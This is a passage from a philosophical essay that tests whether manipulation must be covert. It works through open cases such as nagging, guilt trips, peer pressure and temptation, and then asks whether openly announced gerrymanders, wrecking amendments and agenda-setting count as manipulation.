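Their argument also treats the ability to resist as fixed, whereas nagging works by reducing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael Cholbi has suggested that some manipulators exploit "ego depletion", the supposed tendency of self-control to weaken with use. Large replication studies have found the laboratory effect to be small or absent, so the theory offers only weak support. But if the tenth request succeeds only because the first nine have tired the parent out, it is misleading to say simply that the parent could have resisted.

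According to the fourth step, the target remains the author of her decision even if she struggles with a temptation and gives in. Dunstan tests this with Sarah, who is trying to drink less, and her friend Percy, who finds her dull when she is sober and keeps buying her drinks. In a second version, Percy secretly gets the barman to announce that Sarah has won free drinks in a lottery. Susser and colleagues would say he manipulates her only in the second version. Dunstan can't see why the decision would be any less hers in that version, since she faces the same drinks and the same struggle.

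Knowing that the drinks come from Percy makes some difference, because Sarah can then be annoyed with him or tell him to stop, and this may help her to refuse. But if she drinks mainly because of the craving, knowing about Percy makes her choice only slightly more her own.

Dunstan also objects that people do not choose their feelings: "One does not make a decision to feel guilt". Someone in an abusive relationship may feel guilty without having done anything wrong, and the guilt may lead her to explain away her partner's violence. Suppose she knows that her partner is trying to make her feel guilty. On Susser and colleagues' account, either she had no choice or she acted on bad reasons, and Dunstan thinks that neither describes her situation adequately. He seems to be right, although many abusers also lie and conceal, and the hidden-influence theory can count that as manipulation.

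Susser and colleagues could drop the argument and keep the definition by treating open pressure as a fourth kind of influence, alongside persuasion, coercion and manipulation. Their theory doesn't rule this out, but they would still have to explain why so many people put nagging and guilt trips in the same category as trickery.

### Is something still hidden?

Another way to defend the definitions is to accept that these cases are manipulation and argue that they often involve something the target doesn't see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who apply peer pressure may exaggerate how much the target's peers will disapprove. If the teenagers would have forgotten the matter by the next day, they have deceived their friend about what would happen if he refused, and the case meets Goodin's definition. Patricia Greenspan thinks such mixtures of pressure and deception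 are typical. She writes that manipulation seems to "have a foot in both" coercion and deception.

In an earlier version of the guilt trip example, from Barnhill's workshop draft *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Janice is going to Brazil, and her father's actual objection is that she should save her money. He talks about the danger to make her feel guilty. He is clearly manipulative, but he is no counterexample to Goodin, because he misleads his daughter about why he objects.

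The father in the published version is sincere, which removes the deception but also makes him less obviously a manipulator. If Janice's parents really will be sick with fear, that is a reason for her to think again, and telling her so looks like rational persuasion. The draft contrasts the guilt trip with the case of a father whose daughter has embezzled money from her employer. Over a weekend he tells her repeatedly that what she did was wrong and that she should return the money. She feels very guilty and returns it. Barnhill argues that this is not manipulation, because the father considers the guilt he causes appropriate.

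But the father who is afraid of New York also considers his daughter's guilt appropriate, so by the draft's standard he isn't manipulating her. To say that he is, we have to judge her guilt by a standard other than his. According to Susser and colleagues, Barnhill's published definition does this by using ideals that are objectively in the target's self-interest. Whether he is manipulating her then depends on how guilty an adult should feel about worrying her parents by visiting New York. Extreme guilt seems excessive for that trip, but it would seem less so if she were going to a war zone for fun.

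In their example of the arguing couple, Susser and colleagues regard the remark about last week's guilt as manipulation. They could say the same of Janice's case, because she knows where her guilt comes from but may not realise how much it is distorting her judgement. However, this would undermine their reply to Sunstein that smokers understand graphic warnings well enough for the influence to be open. Janice understands her father at least as well as a smoker understands a picture of a diseased lung. If his influence is hidden because she doesn't know exactly how guilt works on her, the warnings' influence is hidden too.

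Klenk anticipates the suggestion that emotional influence always has a hidden part, and offers cases in which the target understands the method unusually well. In one, Zaire works in online marketing and is an expert on targeted advertising. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She had not planned to have children, and she knows exactly what the advertisers are doing, but she begins to have doubts. Klenk thinks the advertisements manipulate her. One could reply that they have only prompted her, harmlessly, to consider a question she had never thought about. But if they do manipulate her, they do so even though she understands how they work.

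The influencer's aim might also be hidden, as Bělohrad's view requires. The nagging child's aim is obvious, but the other cases may involve unspoken motives. The teenagers, for example, may want company in breaking a rule, or want to feel less uneasy about their own smoking. But people who give honest advice also have motives they don't mention, so if an unspoken motive were enough, much rational persuasion would be manipulation.

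To test the defence properly, we need a case in which nothing is hidden. Rudinow described one that comes close, and Barnhill retells it. Jones is about to leave for his weekly poker game after two weeks without an evening at home. His wife appears in a see-through nightdress and starts to seduce him. He protests that he doesn't want to be tempted, says she isn't really interested in sex, and accuses her of trying to manipulate him into staying. She admits it immediately, and adds that he knows that she knows how often they have been having sex. Rudinow thinks she is nevertheless trying to manipulate him, and Barnhill agrees.

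Suppose the nagging child is equally frank and announces that he will ask every two minutes until bedtime, that he knows his father is tired, and that he expects to win. This seems less manipulative than ordinary nagging. By stating his terms, the child has turned his nagging into a petty threat, and Ware's word for what cunning children do to their parents, "blackmail", begins to fit. But frankness does not make Jones's wife or the alcoholic's rival less manipulative in the same way, because their methods work on a desire that the target is trying to control, and announcing the plan does nothing to weaken that desire. Looking for a hidden element therefore explains some of the doubt about nagging, but it doesn't explain away open temptation.

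### How do people use the word?

A defender of Goodin or Ware could say that the definition captures the strict sense of "manipulation" and that nagging is manipulation only in a loose sense. People do disagree about other uses of the word. Barnhill notes that viewers often dispute whether a sad film is manipulative, and that she and her friends disagreed about Barack Obama's "Yes We Can" speeches.

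No published study appears to have tested whether ordinary speakers apply the word "manipulation" to open nagging, guilt trips or peer pressure. The evolutionary psychologist David Buss and his colleagues have written about "manipulation" in everyday life, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they use the word roughly to mean "influence", so we can't tell from their findings which kinds of influence other people would call manipulative. Experimental philosophers have asked people whether a manipulated person acts freely, but in debates about free will "manipulation" typically means the wholesale reprogramming of someone's mind.

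The evidence therefore consists mostly of philosophers' reports about their own usage, which tend to favour the counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that one could reasonably call nagging and guilt trips manipulation, but that not everyone will agree about every tactic on its list. The description of Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) lists nagging and emotional blackmail with gaslighting and flattery as everyday examples. Dunstan, more cautiously, says his own examples, which include peer pressure, are intuitively manipulative "to me, first and foremost".

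Wood, discussing advertising, says he finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that people can be manipulated without being deceived. Klenk argues that if manipulation were hidden by definition, anyone who complained about blatant manipulation would have failed to grasp the concept. But the complaint makes sense, which is some evidence against the definition. It isn't conclusive, because a remark can make sense and still misuse a word, as when someone complains that tomatoes are a dull vegetable even though a botanist would call them fruit.

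A survey could do better by offering a choice of labels. Someone who reads about Janice and has to answer yes or no to "Did her father manipulate her?" may say yes because no better word is offered. If the alternatives included "pressured" and "persuaded", a defender of the hidden-influence theory should expect most people to choose one of them. It would also help to give half the participants a version that differs only in that the father conceals what he is doing.

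Defenders might also argue that nagging isn't manipulation because it has its own name, but so does gaslighting, which few people would hesitate to call manipulation. The argument could draw on Barnhill, who excludes lying and intimidation from her definition and worries that the exclusions look ad hoc. She suggests that the core concept of manipulation may include both, but that people have "carved out" these common kinds of behaviour and given them separate words. Perhaps they have done the same with nagging, but a separate word alone doesn't show that nagging isn't manipulation.

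Susser and colleagues cannot easily dismiss ordinary usage, because they argue for their definition partly on the grounds that it explains why people feel like puppets when they learn that someone has manipulated them. If that experience supports the definition, then reports of feeling manipulated by parents and partners whose methods are in plain view should count against it.

### Manipulation as pressure

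Several rival definitions are meant to cover open pressure. On the simplest, to manipulate someone is to put pressure on them that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King took this approach in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), one of the first long philosophical discussions of manipulation. In an example quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a physician makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but finds it "awkward and difficult" to resist and agrees in order to stay on good terms. Faden, Beauchamp and King place such cases between persuasion and coercion and classify them as manipulation.

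Nagging is a paradigm case of manipulation on this view, because the child makes refusal unpleasant but not impossible. The view also needs an upper limit to separate manipulation from coercion. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that coercion involves incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person not to comply. A child's whining is rarely that strong.

As a complete definition, however, the pressure account would exclude the caller who falsely tells voters that their polling place has closed, since he puts no pressure on them. Most of its supporters avoid this by saying only that pressure is one way to manipulate people. The more serious objection is that even this weaker claim counts too many kinds of pressure as manipulation. In one of Barnhill's examples, two shoppers grab the same ten-dollar coat at a clearance sale. One glares and says, "Let it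 go, or you'll be sorry!" The other doesn't believe he would hurt her but lets go anyway. He has pressured her while leaving her more than one acceptable option, but Barnhill calls this intimidation, and it seems too crude to be manipulation.

Another difficult case is someone who keeps offering good arguments after the listener has asked him to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this case against Marcia Baron's suggestion that manipulativeness is a vice of trying too hard to influence people. It is an equal problem for the pressure account. His persistence makes it unpleasant to go on disagreeing, just as the child's makes it unpleasant to go on refusing, but it would be odd to call him manipulative for repeating a sound argument. One could say that he manipulates only those who give in to be rid of him. In that case, whether pressure is manipulative depends partly on how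 it works on the target.

### Deception or playing on a weakness

Rudinow reached a similar conclusion in 1978. He first proposed that to attempt manipulation is to attempt to influence someone's behaviour by deception, by pressure or by playing on a supposed weakness. He then argued that pressure is manipulative only when the influencer directs it at a supposed weakness that will leave the target unable to resist. This made the separate mention of pressure unnecessary, so he removed it, leaving either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. He also required that the influencer be trying to change the target's goals.

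This account handles the coat sale reasonably well if the man glares at whoever is holding the other sleeve and has no view about her character. It also gives the expected answer about the alcoholic's rival, who chooses his method because of her addiction. Whether the child is manipulating his parent depends on what he supposes about the parent. If he nags his father and not his mother because he has learned that his father gives in when tired, he is exploiting a weakness. A younger child who just keeps saying what he wants may suppose nothing about anybody, in which case he isn't manipulating anyone.

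Apart from the usual complaint about "either... or" definitions, it is unclear what counts as a weakness. Barnhill thinks guilt trips play on a tendency to feel excessive guilt, on low self-esteem, or "just tender-heartedness". But tender-heartedness is often a virtue, and Rick, the charity worker who asked Valerie for money, also relied on her concern for others without manipulating her. Barnhill defines a weakness as a trait likely to make someone fall short of an ideal in ways that are typically not in their interest. By this definition, Rick does not exploit a weakness if Valerie's sympathy for people in need is no greater than it should be. But to apply it, we must first decide how much sympathy or guilt is right.

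### Manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake

Noggle (2025) tries to explain what trickery and pressure have in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his theory defines manipulation as influence that operates by inducing a mistake. A trickster gets the target to adopt a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state. Someone who applies manipulative pressure gets the target to make the mistake of acting against her better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia, or weakness of will. Noggle (2026) returns to the theory's four main elements in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation*.

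This is much better than a definition whose parts are joined by "or", and it fits two of the four cases very well. The recovering alcoholic drinks even though she thinks she shouldn't, and the boy who takes the cigarette probably thinks he should refuse it. It also explains what is wrong with the pressure account, since the man who repeats his sound argument needn't cause anyone to make a mistake.

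The theory counts nagging as manipulation if a weak-willed parent buys the child an ice cream before dinner despite judging that the child shouldn't have one. But Dunstan's father buys the toy because, after days of badgering, buying it really has become the better choice. He makes no mistake, so on Noggle's theory the child has not manipulated him. Two children could therefore nag in the same way, and only the one with the weak-willed father would be a manipulator. Noggle could soften this by saying that both children acted manipulatively if both hoped their fathers would give in out of weakness, but a child who just wants the toy may not care why his father gives in.

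An example from Barnhill's draft strengthens the objection. One partner wants to go on a family camping trip and the other doesn't. While they are discussing it, the first calls out, "Hey kids! Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer, and the reluctant partner agrees rather than disappoint them. Everyone can see what has happened. Now that the children are excited, agreeing may well be the right decision, so the reluctant partner shows no weakness of will and has no faulty belief. Barnhill still regards this as manipulation, but of a situation rather than a person, and she sets it aside because she has no account that covers both.

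Noggle could set it aside too, since he has long distinguished psychological from situational manipulation. He could group the badgered father and the outmanoeuvred partner with Smith's admitting officer, who also responded sensibly to a situation someone else had arranged. This reply is reasonable but moves much ordinary nagging out of the theory that was supposed to explain it. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) questions a broader assumption on which the theory seems to depend, that manipulators always bypass or subvert their targets' rational capacities. Cohen also doubts that manipulative pressure works through weakness of will, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as open.

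### Manipulation as careless influence

Klenk avoids these questions about the target by defining manipulation entirely by what the influencer does and cares about. On his account, a person acts manipulatively when both of these are true:

1. He aims to get the target to do, think or feel something by using a certain method.
2. He disregards whether that method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

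According to Klenk, a typical manipulator would have chosen the same method even if it did not reveal the target's reasons. He may believe, even correctly, that the target has excellent reasons, but he is manipulative because he doesn't care whether his method helps the target see them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Klenk describes this indifference as negligence in later work.

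Nagging seems to be a clear case of manipulation. A child nagging for ice cream repeats himself because repetition works, and he would do so whether or not his parent learned anything about the merits of ice cream. On this account, his nagging is manipulative whether or not it is obvious and whether the parent is weak-willed or sensible. The account also distinguishes nagging from repeating a sound argument, if the person arguing wants his listener to understand it and isn't just wearing him down.

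The obvious objection is that a great deal of influence is careless in this sense. Parents, for example, get small children into their coats by whatever method is quickest. Klenk agrees that this is manipulative but says manipulation is often permissible, particularly with young children. His reply is consistent, since his definition is morally neutral, but the definition also counts a man who wears cologne on a date as manipulative if he doesn't care whether the scent reveals any reason to like him.

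A less obvious problem concerns reasons that the influencer creates. An armed robber wants his victim to see that she has a very good reason to hand over her money, because he will shoot her if she doesn't. He chose a threat to make that reason clear, so he isn't careless about revealing it, and Klenk can say that he coerces her without manipulating her. But the frank child who announces that he will keep asking until bedtime also wants his father to see a reason he has created. If such reasons count, the child isn't a manipulator. If they don't, the robber may be one, and Klenk loses the distinction between manipulation and coercion that he wanted to preserve.

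The father who fears for Janice's safety is a difficult case for a similar reason. Klenk says that all his counterexamples to the hidden-influence theory, including this one, count as manipulation on his own account. But the father believes that his fear is a reason for Janice to stay at home, and he tells her about it repeatedly. He may well want her to see that reason. Klenk would have to show that the father is interested only in producing guilt and would have used any other method that produced it equally well, but Barnhill does not describe him that way.

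The following table compares the four accounts, assuming that the influencers behave as described at the start of this section.

| | Nagging child | Teenagers with the cigarette | Father who fears New York | Rival of the recovering alcoholic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-coercive pressure | Manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation | Doubtful, since he attaches no cost to refusing |
| Rudinow | Only if he is playing on a supposed weakness | Manipulation, if they are playing on a need for approval | Depends on whether her readiness to feel guilty is a weakness | Manipulation |
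| Noggle (2025) | Only if the parent acts against their better judgement | Only if the boy acts against his better judgement | Only if her guilt is excessive or she acts against her better judgement | Manipulation |
| Klenk | Manipulation, unless he means to show the parent the cost of refusing | Manipulation, with the same exception | Doubtful, since he may want her to see his reason | Manipulation |

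Critics of the covert-influence view usually mention nagging first, but a stronger counterexample is the rival who keeps offering drinks to a colleague who wants to stay sober. She knows why he is doing it, and she drinks anyway. A defender of the view can plausibly say that a nagged parent has accepted a bad bargain, or that a worried father is giving his daughter a reason, but neither description fits this case. The pressure account does not clearly cover it either, but only because temptation is not quite the same as pressure. For Goodin, Ware, and Susser and colleagues, the rival's openness is enough to show that he did not manipulate her. But it is hard to believe that he could have cleared himself of manipulation just by telling her his plan.

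## Is gerrymandering manipulation when it is done in the open?

The alcoholic's rival acts openly, but he still has to get the alcoholic to drink. A party that redraws electoral districts may not need to get anyone to do anything. Yet Noggle and Whitfield both list redrawn maps as political manipulation.

### Fifty voters and three maps

Suppose a small state has fifty voters. Twenty support the Greens and thirty support the Blues. There are five districts of ten voters each, and a party needs six votes to win a district. Here are three ways of drawing the map:

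| Map | Green and Blue votes by district | Green seats | Blue seats | Wasted Green votes | Wasted Blue votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every district alike | 4 to 6 in all five | 0 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Seats in proportion to votes | 7 to 3 in two, 2 to 8 in three | 2 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Green gerrymander | 6 to 4 in three, 1 to 9 in two | 3 | 2 | 2 | 18 |

A vote is "wasted" here if it goes to a losing candidate or adds to a majority the winner already has. Winning all five seats takes thirty votes, so twenty are wasted on every map, and whoever draws the map can decide whose votes those are. The third map spreads twelve Blue voters over three districts that they narrowly lose ("cracking") and puts the other eighteen into two districts that they win easily ("packing"). The Greens take three of the five seats with 40 per cent of the vote. They could not win a fourth, which would take twenty-four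 votes.

Now suppose the Greens control the committee that draws the districts. They replace the second map with the third and announce at a press conference that they are doing it to gain a seat. At the next election, all fifty people vote as they did before.

By Goodin's test, the Greens have not manipulated the voters. They have deceived nobody, and on the but-for reading they have not acted against anyone's putative will, since each voter votes as they would have anyway. This second result also holds for a secret gerrymander. According to Noggle, Goodin recognised that lying about such tactics helps politicians get away with them. But if the Greens had claimed that they were only tidying up the boundaries, the fifty voters would still have voted the same way. The lie might have kept the Blues from campaigning against the map, but then the Greens would have manipulated them by lying, not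 by redrawing the boundaries.

Ware's first condition fails for a similar reason, since the map has not changed any voter's choices, values or reasons. Susser and colleagues' theory is about influence on a person's decisions, so it doesn't cover manipulation of an electoral system, whether secret or open. Other theories have the same gap. Noggle points out that if manipulation means offering people bad reasons, gerrymandering is not manipulation, because a district map doesn't offer voters any reasons.

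Whitfield distinguishes the manipulation of individuals from the manipulation of committees, institutions and states, so one could treat the electorate as a whole as the target. If the electorate is an agent, it would have chosen a Blue majority under the old map and has chosen a Green one under the new map, so its choice has changed, as Goodin and Ware require. But the electorate knows what the Greens did, so both definitions still exclude the open version. It's also doubtful that an electorate makes choices as a person does, since "the state chose the Greens" may just be a way of reporting the count.

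### Gerrymanders that politicians announced

Legislators have gerrymandered openly. In 2016, North Carolina's legislature had to redraw its congressional districts after a federal court found that the previous map was a racial gerrymander. David Lewis, who co-chaired the redistricting committee, proposed drawing the new map "to give a partisan advantage to 10 Republicans and 3 Democrats". He said he did not think a map with eleven Republicans and two Democrats was possible. The committee adopted partisan advantage as a written criterion. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), which concerned the new map, the US Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering, because the Constitution gives them no workable standard for doing so.

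The redistricting of 2025 and 2026 was just as open. States usually redraw their districts after the census at the start of each decade, but President Trump urged Texas to do it early. He told reporters in July 2025, "Just a very simple redrawing, we pick up five seats" (Cameron, *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, 2026). Texas Republicans redrew the map that August. California's Democrats responded with their own map, which the state's voters approved. Republicans in eight states redrew dozens of districts, according to the Associated Press' *Trump-backed Republican redistricting sought a midterm edge. It didn't work* (2026).

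Court rulings both helped and limited this effort. In April 2026 the US Supreme Court weakened the Voting Rights Act's protection of majority-Black districts, which led more Southern states to redraw their maps. Virginia's Supreme Court invalidated that state's new maps, as Axios reported in *2026 map swings back toward Trump* (2026). Missouri courts blocked the Republican plan there, and voters rejected it in November.

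According to Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026), Democrats had needed to beat Kamala Harris's 2024 margins by 3.1 points to win the House, but by June the new maps had raised that to 4.9 points. In November, Democrats won at least 257 of the 435 seats. The Associated Press concluded that the Republican plan had not worked, and it didn't save the party's majority. But Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, estimated that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. Whether the new maps were successful gerrymanders depends on this comparison with the old ones.

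Republicans lost many of the seats they had targeted because the mapmakers had assumed people would vote roughly as they did in 2024. The Greens' map has the same weakness. They win three districts by six votes to four, so if two Green voters in each of these districts switch to the Blues, the Blues win all five seats.

Real redistricting also changes some people's votes. According to the Associated Press, about three in five voting-age residents of Republican Monica De La Cruz's redrawn Texas district were new to it, which made it harder for her to compete, and she lost. Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat who won in a redrawn Florida district, said that the redistricting had angered voters. But a gerrymander doesn't depend on such effects, which in these cases hurt the party that drew the maps.

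### Wrecking amendments change people's votes

Gerrymandering is therefore a somewhat indirect objection to the idea that manipulation must be hidden, since most definitions would exclude it even if it were secret. A wrecking amendment is a more direct objection. Suppose sixty of a hundred legislators support a bill to provide free school meals. Its forty opponents propose an amendment that would take the money from teachers' pensions. Twenty supporters like this way of paying for the meals and join the opponents to pass the amendment by sixty votes to forty. The other forty supporters would rather have no bill than the amended one, so they and the opponents vote against it, and it fails by twenty votes to eighty.

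Forty legislators have rejected a bill they would otherwise have passed. On the but-for reading, the opponents have acted against those legislators' putative will, so the answer to Goodin's second question is yes. Ware's first two conditions also hold, because the opponents changed forty choices by removing the chance to vote for the original bill. The opponents are not manipulators on either definition, but only because everyone in the chamber can read the amendment and guess why they proposed it. If wrecking amendments are manipulation even when everyone understands them, Goodin is wrong to require deception and Ware is wrong to require ignorance.

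Something similar may have happened in 1956, in a case William Riker discusses in *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986). The House of Representatives was considering federal aid for schools, and Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment denying it to segregated ones. Many Republicans voted for the amendment and then joined most Southern Democrats in opposing the bill, which failed. Political scientists still disagree about whether it would have passed without the amendment. Powell sincerely wanted to end segregation, so if anyone manipulated the House, it was the members who supported his amendment to defeat the bill.

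A defender of the hidden-influence theory could say that the forty legislators made a sensible decision about the bill before them, and that nobody interfered with their thinking. Noggle distinguishes psychological manipulation, which undermines people's autonomy while they are forming a will, from situational manipulation, which limits what they can do with the will they have formed. The forty legislators knew what they wanted, but they no longer had a way to vote for it. The defender can reasonably call this a different kind of interference, but it still interferes with a particular person's decision.

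### Riker and the aviation club

Riker invented the word "heresthetic" for the art of structuring the world so that one can win. He didn't define it formally but described a series of cases in which politicians divide their opponents, redraw districts or choose the order of votes. He distinguished it from persuasion because it is strategic and doesn't require changing anyone's mind, and he didn't think there was anything wrong with it.

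One of his cases concerns the chairman of an aviation club who arranged a series of votes on which planes to lease so that the club would choose the ones he preferred. A simplified version shows how this can work. Suppose the club has thirty members and has to choose between a trainer, a tourer and a seaplane:

- Ten members prefer the trainer, then the tourer, then the seaplane.
- Ten prefer the tourer, then the seaplane, then the trainer.
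- Ten prefer the seaplane, then the trainer, then the tourer.

In a vote between two planes, the trainer beats the tourer by twenty votes to ten. The tourer beats the seaplane by the same margin, and the seaplane beats the trainer. If the chairman wants the trainer, he can begin with a vote between the other two. The tourer wins that vote and then loses to the trainer. He could get either of the other planes by saving it for the last vote instead.

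Riker argued that the chairman "could not have constructed an outcome-neutral agenda", and that it would be odd to expect him to act against his own interests. The first point is correct. Whichever plane the club ends up with, twenty members would have preferred one of the others, so the chairman hasn't frustrated the will of the club. But this doesn't show that he was entitled to choose for the club. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument about unavoidable influences with the example of a man in a crowded subway car. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door so that the rival misses his interview. The chairman could also have drawn the order of the votes from a hat without acting against his own interests.

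Riker extended his defence to gerrymandering, arguing that there is no uniquely correct way to draw districts. The fifty-voter state partly supports him, because making every district alike seems impartial but leaves the Greens without a seat. Noggle replies that even if no map is uniquely correct, some may be more legitimate than others. In the club's case, preferences go round in a circle, so none of the planes has a better claim than the others, but preferences between two parties can't form a circle. Thirty of the fifty voters prefer the Blues, and of the three maps only the gerrymander gives the Greens a majority. One could object that people vote for local representatives, not for a statewide majority, but that is a reason to draw districts around towns or valleys, not to suit a party.

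Openness matters more in the club than in the state. Suppose the members know the order of the votes and each other's preferences. The ten who like the trainer least can work out that the tourer would lose to it in the final vote. If they vote for the seaplane in the first round, it beats the tourer and then the trainer, and the chairman's plan fails. Whitfield might call these ten members manipulators too, because his examples of manipulation include a voter who misreports her preferences to get a better result. In the state, the Blues can't defeat the Greens' map by voting differently. A Blue voter in a district that her party wins by nine votes to one may know her vote is wasted, but she can't cast it in the district next door. Her party has to stop the map, as Missouri's voters did, or win over some Greens.

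### Could an announced gerrymander still be hidden?

Whitfield wants his definition to cover redrawn maps, but it requires the manipulator's intentions to be deniable. The Greens can't deny their intentions after the press conference, and Lewis and Trump could not plausibly have denied theirs. But Cameron reports that the chairman of Florida's Republican Party, Evan Power, told *Newsweek* that the state's new map reflected "major population changes" since 2020. Whitfield's definition might therefore count Florida's map as manipulation but not Texas's, although Republicans hoped to gain seats from both in the same way.

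Whitfield could reply that an open aim may conceal another one. In American law, legislators accused of sorting voters by race can defend themselves by saying that they sorted them by party, so they have a reason to advertise a partisan aim. If North Carolina's legislators also had a racial aim, their openness about the partisan one made the racial one easier to deny. This reply may be right about some maps, but it doesn't apply to the Greens, who have no other aim.

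The political theorist Andrew Sabl suggested in 2011 that a procedure can be public and still be unintelligible. Noggle explains Sabl's idea of "heresthetic overload", in which politicians release huge amounts of information, or encourage others to, and then offer a biased interpretation of it. Procedures are especially suited to this because they are complicated. It often isn't rational for outsiders to learn enough about them to notice what the politicians are doing, so the politicians don't need to hide anything.

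This fits Ware's definition well, because his third condition holds if the target doesn't understand the influence, even if everything about it is on the public record. The definition also covers the constituents of the legislators who voted on school meals. A parent may read that her representative voted against free meals and never learn that he did so because of an amendment about pensions. If she then votes against him because he opposed free meals, his opponents have used only public documents to influence her in a way she doesn't understand.

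The argument works less well for gerrymandering. According to PBS's *Republicans won the redistricting battle*, nearly 145 million people were living in states with new congressional districts. Most of them probably couldn't have explained how the new boundaries affected their own district. But it is easy to understand that a party wants five more seats, and Californians and Missourians were able to vote on their maps. Even if no one had understood the maps, that would meet only Ware's third condition. His first would still fail, because the maps need not change anyone's choices.

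### Tricks and traps

Noggle suggests comparing psychological manipulation to a trick and situational manipulation to a trap, a comparison that doesn't depend entirely on secrecy. A trick gets someone to choose one option over others without removing any of them, while a trap closes options that were open before. Traps work best when the prey doesn't recognise them, so people usually disguise them. This would explain why situational manipulation so often involves deception, even though deception isn't what makes it a trap.

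The comparison to a trap suits the wrecking amendment, which closed off the original bill, and Smith at the clinic, whose police escort left the admitting officer unable to refuse. It suits the Greens' map less well, because every Blue voter can still vote for a Blue candidate. The Blues have lost an option they had only as a group, which was to turn thirty votes into a majority of the seats.

Many acts that close off options, such as a council's ban on fireworks, aren't manipulation. Noggle suggests that situational manipulation may be a kind of power grab, in which someone gains power by exploiting rules that were not meant for that purpose. On this view, drawing boundaries and setting agendas are supposed to be administrative tasks, and the Greens have used one of them to gain power. This explains why their openness makes no difference, since people can misuse a rule in public.

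However, people often disagree about what a rule is for. Many American states leave districting to elected politicians, who were unlikely to treat it as a purely administrative task. California's voters approved a map whose declared purpose was to gain seats for one party. If the purpose of a power depends on what the voters who grant it want, the California map was not a misuse of that power, however many Republican votes it wasted. The suggestion also comes close to a moralized definition, because a power grab in Noggle's sense is illegitimate.

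Noggle also considers a simpler explanation. Parties usually disguise their gerrymanders, and the disguise is manipulative, so people may come to think of gerrymandering itself as manipulative. If this explanation is right, people who know that a party announced its aim should be more willing to call its map unfair than manipulative. A survey could test this by describing the same map to two groups and telling only one that the party had lied about its purpose.

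### Does one concept cover both?

Ordinary usage gives some support to treating gerrymandering separately. People say that a party manipulated the boundaries or the election, but it would be strange to say that it manipulated a particular voter just because her house is now in a different district. Cohen distinguishes two main senses of "manipulate". The first, from the Latin word for "hand", is handling something, as when an orthopaedist manipulates a fracture, and the second is influencing people's psychology. Gerrymandering seems closer to the first sense, with the electoral system as the thing handled. People disapprove of it for its effect on the result, much as they disapprove of traders who manipulate a market.

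If this is right, excluding gerrymandering is only a minor problem for Susser and colleagues, because they set out to define the manipulation of people. It is a bigger problem for Goodin, whose subject was political power. But neither can exclude wrecking amendments for the same reason, because a wrecking amendment gets particular people to vote differently.

Another possibility is that one concept covers all these cases but has no definition. The philosopher Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she connected the word with features such as deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness and interference with rational deliberation, but held that none is necessary or sufficient. Cohen developed a more detailed version in 2025, in which manipulation is a "cluster concept". In his chapter on the anatomy of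 manipulation, he lists ten criteria, and the more of them a case meets, the closer it is to a typical case of manipulation.

The Greens' map fails several of these criteria. The Greens did not act on the voters' minds, exploit a psychological vulnerability, subvert anyone's rational control or conceal what they were doing. But Cohen's criteria also include whether the influence is for the influencer's own sake, whether it makes the target a pawn in a larger plan, and how it affects the target. The map benefits the Greens at the Blues' expense and moves Blue voters around rather like pawns. It therefore has something in common with typical manipulation, and a secret gerrymander would have more. This result is attractive because it allows secrecy to make a map more manipulative without being necessary for manipulation.

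Even so, Cohen's theory may not apply to gerrymandering. He says he is interested only in the psychological sense of the word, although he includes "indirect" manipulation, which works through the target's surroundings. In one of his examples, a beggar follows a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop and then asks the father for money. The father gives it to him, and by his own values he is right to do so. Although the beggar has used the situation, he has still got the father to make a decision. Cohen also thinks that influence is manipulation only if we can see the influencer as operating the target like a mechanism. The Greens arguably don't operate the voters and only rely on them to vote as usual.

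A drawback of the cluster view is that it draws no sharp boundary between manipulation and other influence, so it may leave the open gerrymander as a borderline case. This is acceptable if the concept is vague, but it doesn't help anyone who needs an answer. The criteria also have no fixed weights. According to Cohen, people recognise manipulation by perception, which determines which combinations of criteria qualify. In politics, however, people's perceptions are often part of the dispute. One person may see the Texas map as manipulation and the California map as a fair response, while a neighbour sees them the other way round, and the theory provides no way to settle their disagreement.

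Cohen could reply that definitions are no better off, since he argues against Gorin and Noggle that we already need some practical understanding of manipulation to apply their definitions correctly. This may be true of difficult cases, but a definition at least makes it clear which facts would matter. Under Goodin's test, someone who accuses a politician of manipulation has to show that the politician deceived people and that they would otherwise have chosen differently. On the cluster view, the politician can't clear himself by disproving any particular point.

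One can also doubt that we need a definition without claiming that none exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the "pragmatic" position and contrasts it with the "principled" one that Ackerman and Cohen hold. Barnhill wrote in 2022 that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature that makes people complain of manipulation, and ask whether it is objectionable, than to define manipulation. In the Greens' map, the feature is that twenty voters get more seats than thirty because the Greens chose where to draw the lines. The Blues can object to this whether or not it is manipulation. The mapmakers in *Rucho v. Common Cause* had also stated their aim openly, and the justices disagreed about whether courts could decide how much partisan advantage was too much.

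## Does an influence lose its force once people know about it?

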